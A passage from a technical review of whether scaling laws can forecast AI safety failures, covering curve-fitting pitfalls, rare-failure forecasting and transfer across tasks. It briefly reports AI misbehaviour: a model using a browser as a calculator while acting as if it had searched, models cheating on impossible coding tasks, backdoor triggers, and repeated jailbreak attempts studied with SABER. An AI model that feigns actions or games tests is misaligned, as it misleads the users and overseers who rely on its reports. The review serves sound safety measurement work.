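| 1,000 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | – |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | – |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | about 13,000 |
| 1 million | – | 1.4% | 2.1% | about 2,000 |
| 10 million | – | 0.80% | 1.8% | about 760 |
| 100 million | – | 0.45% | 1.6% | about 410 |

For large samples, the number of trials comes from

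trials = ((1.64 · √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 · √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p))²

where p is the rate under the power law and q is the rate with the floor. The last two rows use exact binomial probabilities, because the expected number of failures is small.

With 400 trials at 100,000 examples, the power law predicts about 10 failures and the other curve about 11.5. The 10 failures observed favour the power law by odds of only 1.1 to 1. Yet software that fitted all three constants would report a floor of zero, because the floor that puts the curve exactly through the three points is slightly negative and zero is the nearest possible value. A developer could easily take this as evidence that there is no floor.

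The choice of curve affects what the developer should buy. If the filter has to stay below 1%, the power law implies that about 4 million examples are enough, while the other curve implies that no number of examples would be.

Even a developer who is sure that the floor is zero cannot extrapolate far beyond these data. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 0.11 to 0.39. At 100 million examples, this gives a failure rate between 0.1% and 1.9%, a range that includes the other curve's prediction.

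The trial counts in the table are also right only if training runs on the same data all have the same failure rate. If those rates have a standard deviation of half a percentage point, telling the curves apart at 100,000 examples takes at least 13 runs, even with unlimited trials for each. Training on a million examples may then cost less, because the curves are twice as far apart there.

### How fitting choices change the answer

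Mistakes in the fitting procedure can shift a floor and an exponent even with hundreds of data points. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs from a published plot and fitted the same formula again. The estimated floor rose from 1.69 to 1.82, and the exponent for data rose from 0.28 to 0.37. With the new exponent, ten times the data would leave 43% of the loss that more data can remove, instead of 52%.

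There were two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller numbers made their optimiser stop too early. They had also rounded the exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

The early stopping also made the results look far more certain than they were. Researchers often estimate the uncertainty of a fit by resampling the data and refitting many times. Here the optimiser barely moved from its starting values each time, so the fits all came out similar. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

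The constants matter because, as Weng explains, developers use scaling laws mainly to divide computing power between model size and data. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the corrected one implies about 20. The error did not affect Chinchilla itself, which used 20, in line with two other methods in the original paper. A developer with only the published formula would have had no other estimate to check it against. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original advice on model size and data holds up under various changes to the analysis.

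Even when the optimisation is correct, very different constants can fit the data almost equally well. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows this with two curves of the same form, fitted to simulated data, whose errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

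They also searched four published sets of language-model training runs for curves that fitted each set at least as well as the one the standard procedure had found. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computing power needed to reach the same loss. Part of the disagreement came from poor optimisation, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

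Their remedy is to report the range of forecasts from all the good fits. An algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates a lower limit on the fitting error in each. It discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit and splits the others into smaller ones. The researcher decides how close to the minimum error a fit must be to count as good, so the resulting range is not a confidence interval. The range also covers only one formula, so a researcher who fits only pure power laws will still miss a floor.

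### Few failures, pass-fail scores and breaks

Language-model loss is measured fairly precisely because each run averages it over a great many tokens. Failure counts are much noisier, and their noise relative to the failure rate grows as a system becomes safer. At a true failure rate of 0.45%, there is a 16% chance of seeing no failures in 400 trials. Under the 3/n rule, seeing none would still leave a 95% upper bound of about 0.75% on the failure rate.

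A failure rate of zero has no logarithm, so an ordinary power-law fit cannot include it. Leaving it out makes the system look less safe than it is. Some researchers add half a failure instead, which turns 0 in 400 into about 0.12%, but the fitted exponent then depends partly on that choice. Fitting the curve with a binomial likelihood avoids the problem because it uses the counts directly.

Pass-fail scores can also change the shape of a curve. Imagine an agent that has to complete 20 steps without breaking a rule. Its error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in data, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30. If the errors are independent, the share of tasks with at least one violation falls like this:

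| Examples | Errors per step | Tasks with a violation | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 99% | – |
| 10,000 | 10% | 88% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 64% | 0.14 |
| 1 million | 2.5% | 40% | 0.21 |
| 10 million | 1.25% | 22% | 0.25 |

A developer who saw only the first two rows would conclude that more data hardly helps. The error per step is easier to extrapolate, but users may care instead about the share of tasks with a violation. The developer can fit a curve to the error per step and convert its forecast into a share of tasks, provided the errors are independent.

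The same effect can make a dangerous ability seem to appear suddenly. If a harmful task takes 20 correct steps, smaller models may fail every time even though accuracy on each step rises steadily with model size. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) credits Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) with showing that a different metric can sometimes remove such a jump. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews later studies, concludes that carefully chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it.

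Some breaks in a trend are real. Lourie and colleagues describe a structural break as a case where the function that fits one part of a curve does not fit the rest (citing *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues, 2023). The plateau in Naumann and colleagues' closed-loop driving tests looks like such a break, since a curve fitted to the results before the plateau would probably have predicted further improvement.

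### How often task scores follow a simple law

To find out how common irregular scaling is, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 language-model tasks from an earlier study. The usual approach predicts a task score from pretraining loss, after a simple transformation that should make the relationship linear. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved this predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

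The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores changed direction in one study but followed a clean line in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Changing the text used to measure the loss could also reverse which of two training sets appeared better.

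These tasks test capability, and nobody has done a comparable count for safety measures. The 39% figure is also specific to one collection of tasks and models, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may make scaling more predictable. Still, safety scores depend on even more choices, including the refusal examples, the threshold and the grader. A developer should therefore check that a safety measure follows a regular trend before relying on a forecast of it.

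### Safety trends that may be capability trends

A smooth, repeatable improvement on a safety benchmark may reflect a general improvement in the model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* with 24 base models and 22 chat models. They gave each model a capability score, a weighted combination of its results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The weights came from the first principal component, the combination that explains the most variation between models. This component explained 72% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models, and the score correlated at 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute.

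They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable chat models tend to score as safer.

| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Correct moral judgements | 0.80 |
| SafetyBench | Correct answers to safety questions | 0.77 |
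| AdvGLUE | Correct answers despite altered text | 0.68 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Resisting plainly harmful requests | 0.08 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.86 |

If general training data raises a model's ETHICS score, a law fitted to that score may mostly describe how capability grows. The same data could make the model look steadily less safe on WMDP. The apparent effect of data on safety therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

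If the safety and performance scores both depend on general capability, more data will improve both, and the safety-performance frontier will seem to move even if the system has learned nothing about handling dangerous cases. To test whether safety labels help, one can train two systems with the same amount of extra ordinary data and give only one of them extra safety labels. Any additional improvement in that system is better evidence that the labels helped than a shift in the frontier alone.

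Improving a system's capabilities can still make it safer. A car that predicts pedestrians' movements more accurately will probably hit fewer of them, even if that improvement does not count as safety research. Ren and colleagues focus mainly on where safety researchers should direct their effort, and they recommend metrics that do not improve automatically with scale. Their correlations compare models that differ in many ways at once, so they cannot show how adding data would affect a single model.

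### Forecasting rare failures

A very low violation rate is hard to forecast because there are few or no observed failures to fit. Several methods address this by estimating how close a system comes to failing. They forecast how failures grow with use, with repeated attacks or from one model to the next, but none of the studies below varied the amount of training data.

A chatbot can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small probability of doing so. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a modest number of queries and use the highest values to forecast how high it will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set.

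The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. If p is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that

−log(−log p) = A · log n + B

for large n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. The formula shrinks it by the same factor for each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would therefore have a probability of about 1.7%, although none of the first 1,000 came close.

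One test of this method used requests for information about dangerous substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all settings, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The first method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

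Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because calculating this from a model's internal probabilities takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for key information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. All the tests drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they do not show what happens when attackers change their approach.

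*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory. It estimated the risk of harmful answers on 30% of a set of 7,725 queries and reliably predicted the risk on the other 70%, but this extrapolates to only about 2.3 times as many queries.

An attacker can also repeat the same request many times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast how many harmful requests will succeed at least once in N attempts. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that have never succeeded then falls as a power law:

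share resisting N attempts = share resisting n attempts · (n/N)^α

The exponent α depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. If 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will still not have succeeded after 1,000.

The method, called SABER, was tested on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of attack, two models and two automatic graders. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation, which uses each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points because it gives a request that failed all 100 times no chance of succeeding later.

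SABER's formula has no floor, so it assumes every request will eventually succeed. If a model reliably refuses some requests, the true curve will level off and the forecast will be too pessimistic. The main test extended the number of attempts only tenfold, which may be too short a range to reveal this. The constants also apply only to one combination of attack, model, grader and set of requests.

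A developer about to release a new model faces a different forecasting problem, because users have not yet sent it any requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. OpenAI takes real conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts instances of different kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses the observed rate of each kind as the forecast, without fitting a curve.

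The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts were correct in 7.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, so it was most useful when the new model behaved differently from the old one. The researchers fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

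The largest forecast error, a factor of 21, was for cases where the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software environments. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

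This method cannot reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

These techniques could make a data-scaling law easier to fit. A developer could train versions of a model on different amounts of safety-labelled data and measure the elicitation probabilities for each version. The developer would then see a fall from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, even if ordinary tests found no failures in either version. The developer would still have to show that the trend holds for larger amounts of data.

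### What a good fit does establish

Suppose the developer of the filter has held performance at 95%, repeated the training runs, and used results from smaller datasets to correctly predict the failure rate at a million examples. They have good reason to trust a forecast for 3 million examples from the same source, with the same labelling rules and the same design. That may be enough to decide whether to buy the data. These results are much weaker support for a forecast at 100 million, where a small floor in the failure rate that hardly affected the earlier results could account for most of the failures.

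The fit does not show that the additional examples caused the improvement, because something else changed along with the data in both experiments. Simulated practice increased in Jeon and colleagues' driving experiment, and the safety margin shrank in Kim and colleagues' robot experiment. A curve could still predict the next result in either series very well, as long as the data and the other factor kept changing together.

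A forecast also cannot show that the finished system meets its safety limit. If the curve predicts a failure rate of 0.8% and the limit is 1%, an unlucky training run could still produce a filter that exceeds the limit, so the developer has to test the finished filter on new cases.

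## Which parts of a fitted law carry over to another task

Suppose a developer has a reliable curve for a filter that detects requests about weapons and wants to reuse it for a filter that detects requests about fraud. In the formula error = a · n^(−b) + c, the form of the curve might carry over, or the exponent b, or the constant a and the floor c.

If the whole fitted law carries over, the developer needs no new measurements. If only the form and the exponent carry over, the developer needs measurements at two amounts of fraud data to find a and c. If only the form carries over, the developer needs measurements at three amounts to find a, c and the exponent, and at a fourth to check the forecast.

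Borrowing the wrong exponent from another task can make a forecast too high or too low by a factor of about two. Suppose the fraud filter misses 8% of harmful requests after training on 1,000 examples, and its miss rate has no floor. With an exponent of 0.25 borrowed from the weapons filter, the forecast for 100,000 examples is 2.5%. The actual miss rate will be 5.0% if the true exponent is 0.10 and 1.3% if it is 0.40.

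### The six cases compared

| Case | Form | Exponent | Constants and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' robot, text and production planning | No fitted curve | None | Safety margin set by hand for each |
| Held-out tests | Same for any finished model | 0.5 for a high-confidence limit | Floor depends on the model |
| Safety probes | Same across tasks and model families, sometimes with an extra constant | For model size, 0.10 to 0.40 across families | Refitted each time |
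| Driving | Power law for displacement error, plateau in some closed-loop tests | 0.19 and 0.40 for displacement error | Floor depends on the network |
| Attacked images | Same as Hoffmann and colleagues' law for text | 0.23 for images, 0.28 to 0.37 for text | Floor depends on image quality and the attack |
| Refusal training | Too few points to tell | 0.13 to 0.44 across three models | Too few points to tell |

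The exponent for held-out tests carries over because it comes from sampling theory and not from a fit.

The probes are the best evidence that a fitted form can carry over. Wu and Wei compared six candidate forms on one family of models. Of the forms with a single constant, the one they chose had the lowest typical error, 0.017, against 0.028 for the next best. It fitted four more families about as well after they refitted its constant for each.

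The exponent relating the probe's error to model size did not carry over between model families. Doubling a model's size multiplies the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. At those rates, halving the error requires a model about six times larger in the first family and several hundred times larger in the second. The label law's exponent for model size was more stable. It was about 0.5 for Qwen2.5, and a single value fitted to all five families was 0.47.

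Constants can fail to carry over even between experiments on the same text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, re-examined a 2023 study of repeated training data by Muennighoff and colleagues, who had borrowed their basic constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Muennighoff's and Hoffmann's teams both used the web collection C4, but they prepared the text differently and used different training code. On 29 runs without repetition, the borrowed constants explained 71% of the variation in loss, while constants refitted to those runs explained 99%. The refit also reversed the study's advice, which had favored small models that repeat the data many times, to favor larger models that repeat it less.

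### What pretraining is worth on a new task

Researchers have also studied transfer by asking how much data from the new task the old data can replace. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some language models only on Python code and others on English text first. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without pretraining. This amount, D_T, followed the formula

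D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For text followed by Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 140 million characters

Pretraining is therefore worth about 470 times as much Python as the developer has. The measured value for this model was closer to 1,000 times, about twice what the formula gives. If the developer had ten times as much Python, D_T would rise by only half, and pretraining would be worth about 70 times that larger dataset.

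When Hernandez and colleagues changed the pretraining data to an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, the exponent β stayed at 0.38, but the exponent α fell to 0.096 and k rose elevenfold.

The formula works only when data from the new task are scarce. When Python data were plentiful, the smallest models did better without pretraining. The team also tested only one target, Python, and measured loss.

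A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), fitted a law with a "transfer gap", the limit on what pretraining could contribute to a task even with unlimited pretraining data. The gap is specific to each pair of data sources, so a developer would have to measure it again for each new task. Neither study fitted its formula to a violation rate.

### Changes in data quality

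Hestness and colleagues found that better model designs lowered a learning curve without making it steeper. This suggests that the exponent depends on the data and the task, so it might carry over to a new model but not to new data.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested the effect of data on a large scale. They made 23 data sets, called QualityPajama, by filtering web text, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite it. They then trained more than 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to each data set. These are some of the fitted values for the data term, with each row adding a filter to the one above:

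| Data set | Constant | Exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Garbled text removed | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The filters lowered the exponent, which slows improvement, but they also lowered the constant. At 10 billion tokens, the loss that more data could remove is about half as large for the last data set as for the first. Because its exponent is higher, the first set would eventually do better, but only with far more data than the largest runs used. In other comparisons the curves crossed sooner, so the data set that does best in a small experiment can be the wrong choice for a large run.

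Some of the shift in exponents may be fitting error. Across the filtered data sets, the constant and the exponent had a rank correlation of 0.96. Fitting errors alone would produce a similar pattern, because a fit that overestimates the exponent compensates with a larger constant. The floor also jumps from row to row. But the curves for these filters differed consistently on many kinds of test text, which noise would not explain.

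The choice of test text also mattered. When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the filtered data sets by their data exponents, the rankings from different test texts had an average correlation of only 0.32, compared with 0.91 for rewritten text. Safety labels vary in quality at least as much as web pages do, but these results all concern loss, and a comparable study of safety would have to measure violations.

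### Changes in the kind of data

An exponent can also depend on what a developer counts as an example. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to use tools and separately varied three kinds of data: environments (sets of tools with their own rules), tasks (problems to solve in an environment) and trajectories (single attempts at a task). The error here is the negative logarithm of the success rate.

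| Data added | Exponent in the main test | Removable error left after a tenfold increase | Exponents across models and domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 39% | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 55% | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Trajectories per task | 0.11 | 78% | 0.09 to 0.13 |

The three types of data ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, training method and domain, so a ranking may carry over to another task even where the exponents do not. The researchers claim only the order, not the exponents' values. The types of data also interact, since adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

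New environments helped most when they differed in more than their content. The exponent was 0.44 for adding new code repositories, apps or websites, and 0.07 for changing only the content inside a fixed environment. The law with three counts of the data explained 98% of the variation in results, while a law with a single combined count explained 83%.

He and his colleagues also tested extrapolation. Using smaller models and at most a quarter of the compute, they predicted a success rate of 51.7% for a larger model and measured 51.3%. The forecast was good, but it covered one domain and did not include violations, and two agents with the same success rate can differ in how badly they fail. The researchers warn readers not to take their results as "evidence that a trained agent is safe, fair, or reliable in deployment".

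By analogy, examples of a new kind of attack may help more than further examples of a known one. Canale's backdoor experiment suggests the same, since safety training usually worked only if the examples included the trigger. But the experiment did not measure separate exponents for new attacks and repeated ones.

### When use differs from testing

A fitted law describes the cases in the test, and the cases in use may be different. There is a simple limit on how much this can matter. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in testing, q(x) its probability in use, and v(x) the chance that the system breaks its constraint on that case. If q(x) is never more than w times p(x), then

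rate in use = Σ q(x) · v(x) ≤ w · Σ p(x) · v(x) = w · rate in testing

The violation rate therefore grows at most w-fold, provided the system behaves the same way on each case as it did in testing.

In the earlier example of disguised requests, 10% of the harmful requests in the test were disguised. The filter missed 5% of those and 0.3% of the others, so its violation rate was 0.77%. If half the harmful requests in use are disguised, w is 5 and the rate can be at most 3.85%. The actual rate is lower, at 2.65%, because some failures come from undisguised requests, which are less common in use than in the test.

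Suppose that another 2% of harmful requests in use are written in a cipher that the test never included. If the filter misses all of them, the rate rises to 4.6%, which is above the limit just calculated. No finite w covers cases that had no chance of appearing in the test. Without some other limit on how common such cases are, or on how often the system fails on them, the test gives no bound. The same problem arises when a developer tests a car in a simulator that cannot produce some of the situations the car will meet on real roads.

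Certification requires more test cases when it allows for a shift. To guarantee a 1% limit in use when w is 5, the developer has to certify a 0.2% limit in testing, which takes about 1,500 cases with no failures instead of 299.

A shift can also change the exponent. Suppose failures on disguised requests fall with an exponent of 0.1 and failures on other requests fall with an exponent of 0.5. With a hundred times the data, the test rate falls from 0.77% to 0.34%, an average exponent of 0.18. In use, where half the requests are disguised, the rate falls from 2.65% to 1.59%, an exponent of 0.11. The w-fold limit holds at both amounts of data, but a developer who borrowed the test exponent would overestimate how much additional labels reduce failures in use.

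Language-model loss has sometimes carried over more predictably. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on a different kind of text was higher than loss on familiar text by a roughly constant amount, and that the two improved together. If violation rates followed the same pattern, a developer would only have to refit the law's floor.

### Safe behaviour on untrained tasks

Safer behaviour can spread to new tasks even when no law predicts by how much. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded "beneficial traits", such as truthfulness and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model trained on the usual data with the same compute. The average change was 9.1 percentage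 points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

Some gains were in domains absent from the trait data. A model whose trait conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score on a test of whether models cheat on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 (higher is better). Another model, whose trait data excluded health and science, still improved on health evaluations.

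The reward mattered more than the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations.

Part of the change was greater caution, as refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But the trait-trained model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers excluded answers that either model had refused, and its scores on science, mathematics and programming tests did not fall. This looks like a better safety-performance frontier, although each model has only one operating point.

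The experiment shows that behaviour can transfer, but not that a fitted law can. The researchers tested only one share of trait data, so there is no curve from which to predict the effect of a 10% share.

Whether behaviour transfers also seems to depend on the training method. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model with documents about aligned or misaligned AI, in a stage before its final training. The choice of documents made no substantial difference on realistic chat and agent evaluations.

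### Conditions for reusing a fit

Before reusing a fit, a developer should check that the new task uses the same definition of safety and the same labelling rules. When Bartoldson and colleagues excluded attacked images that no longer showed the labelled object, their estimate of human accuracy rose by six points. A curve that levels off near one estimate would be wrong by several points under the other definition.

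Data quality and failure types should also be similar. The evidence is mostly indirect, because QualityPajama measured loss and the agent study measured success. Canale's backdoor experiment supports the claim about failure types, but it is a small and extreme case.

The training method should stay the same too. In Jeon and colleagues' driving experiment, collision results stopped improving with imitation learning but kept improving with reinforcement learning on the same kind of scenes. Even a single training setting can matter. Lovelace and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, cut the fitted penalty for repeating data by about 70%.

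The developer then needs a few measurements on the new task to refit the constants. Muennighoff and colleagues' study shows what can happen when constants are borrowed without refitting. It is less clear how many measurements are enough. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a developer deciding whether to collect more data first train on 1% and 10% of the existing data, which takes little compute and shows how steep the curve is.

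The last condition, that no adversary adapts to the system, rests mainly on argument. An attacker chooses which cases the system meets, so w can be very large. If one harmful test request in a million uses a trick that always works, and attackers switch entirely to that trick, w is a million and the limit is useless. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem also shows, in a constructed example, that a stronger attack can raise the floor. A direct test would be to fit a curve, let attackers respond to the system, and fit the curve again.

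An exponent might not carry over even if all five conditions hold. A developer could test this by fitting a law on one safety task, keeping its exponent, and refitting only a and c from two small amounts of data on a second task. If the exponent carries over, the forecast for a much larger amount should be at least as good as one from a curve fitted entirely to the second task. Wu and Wei's six data sets, with up to a million labels each, are large enough for this test.
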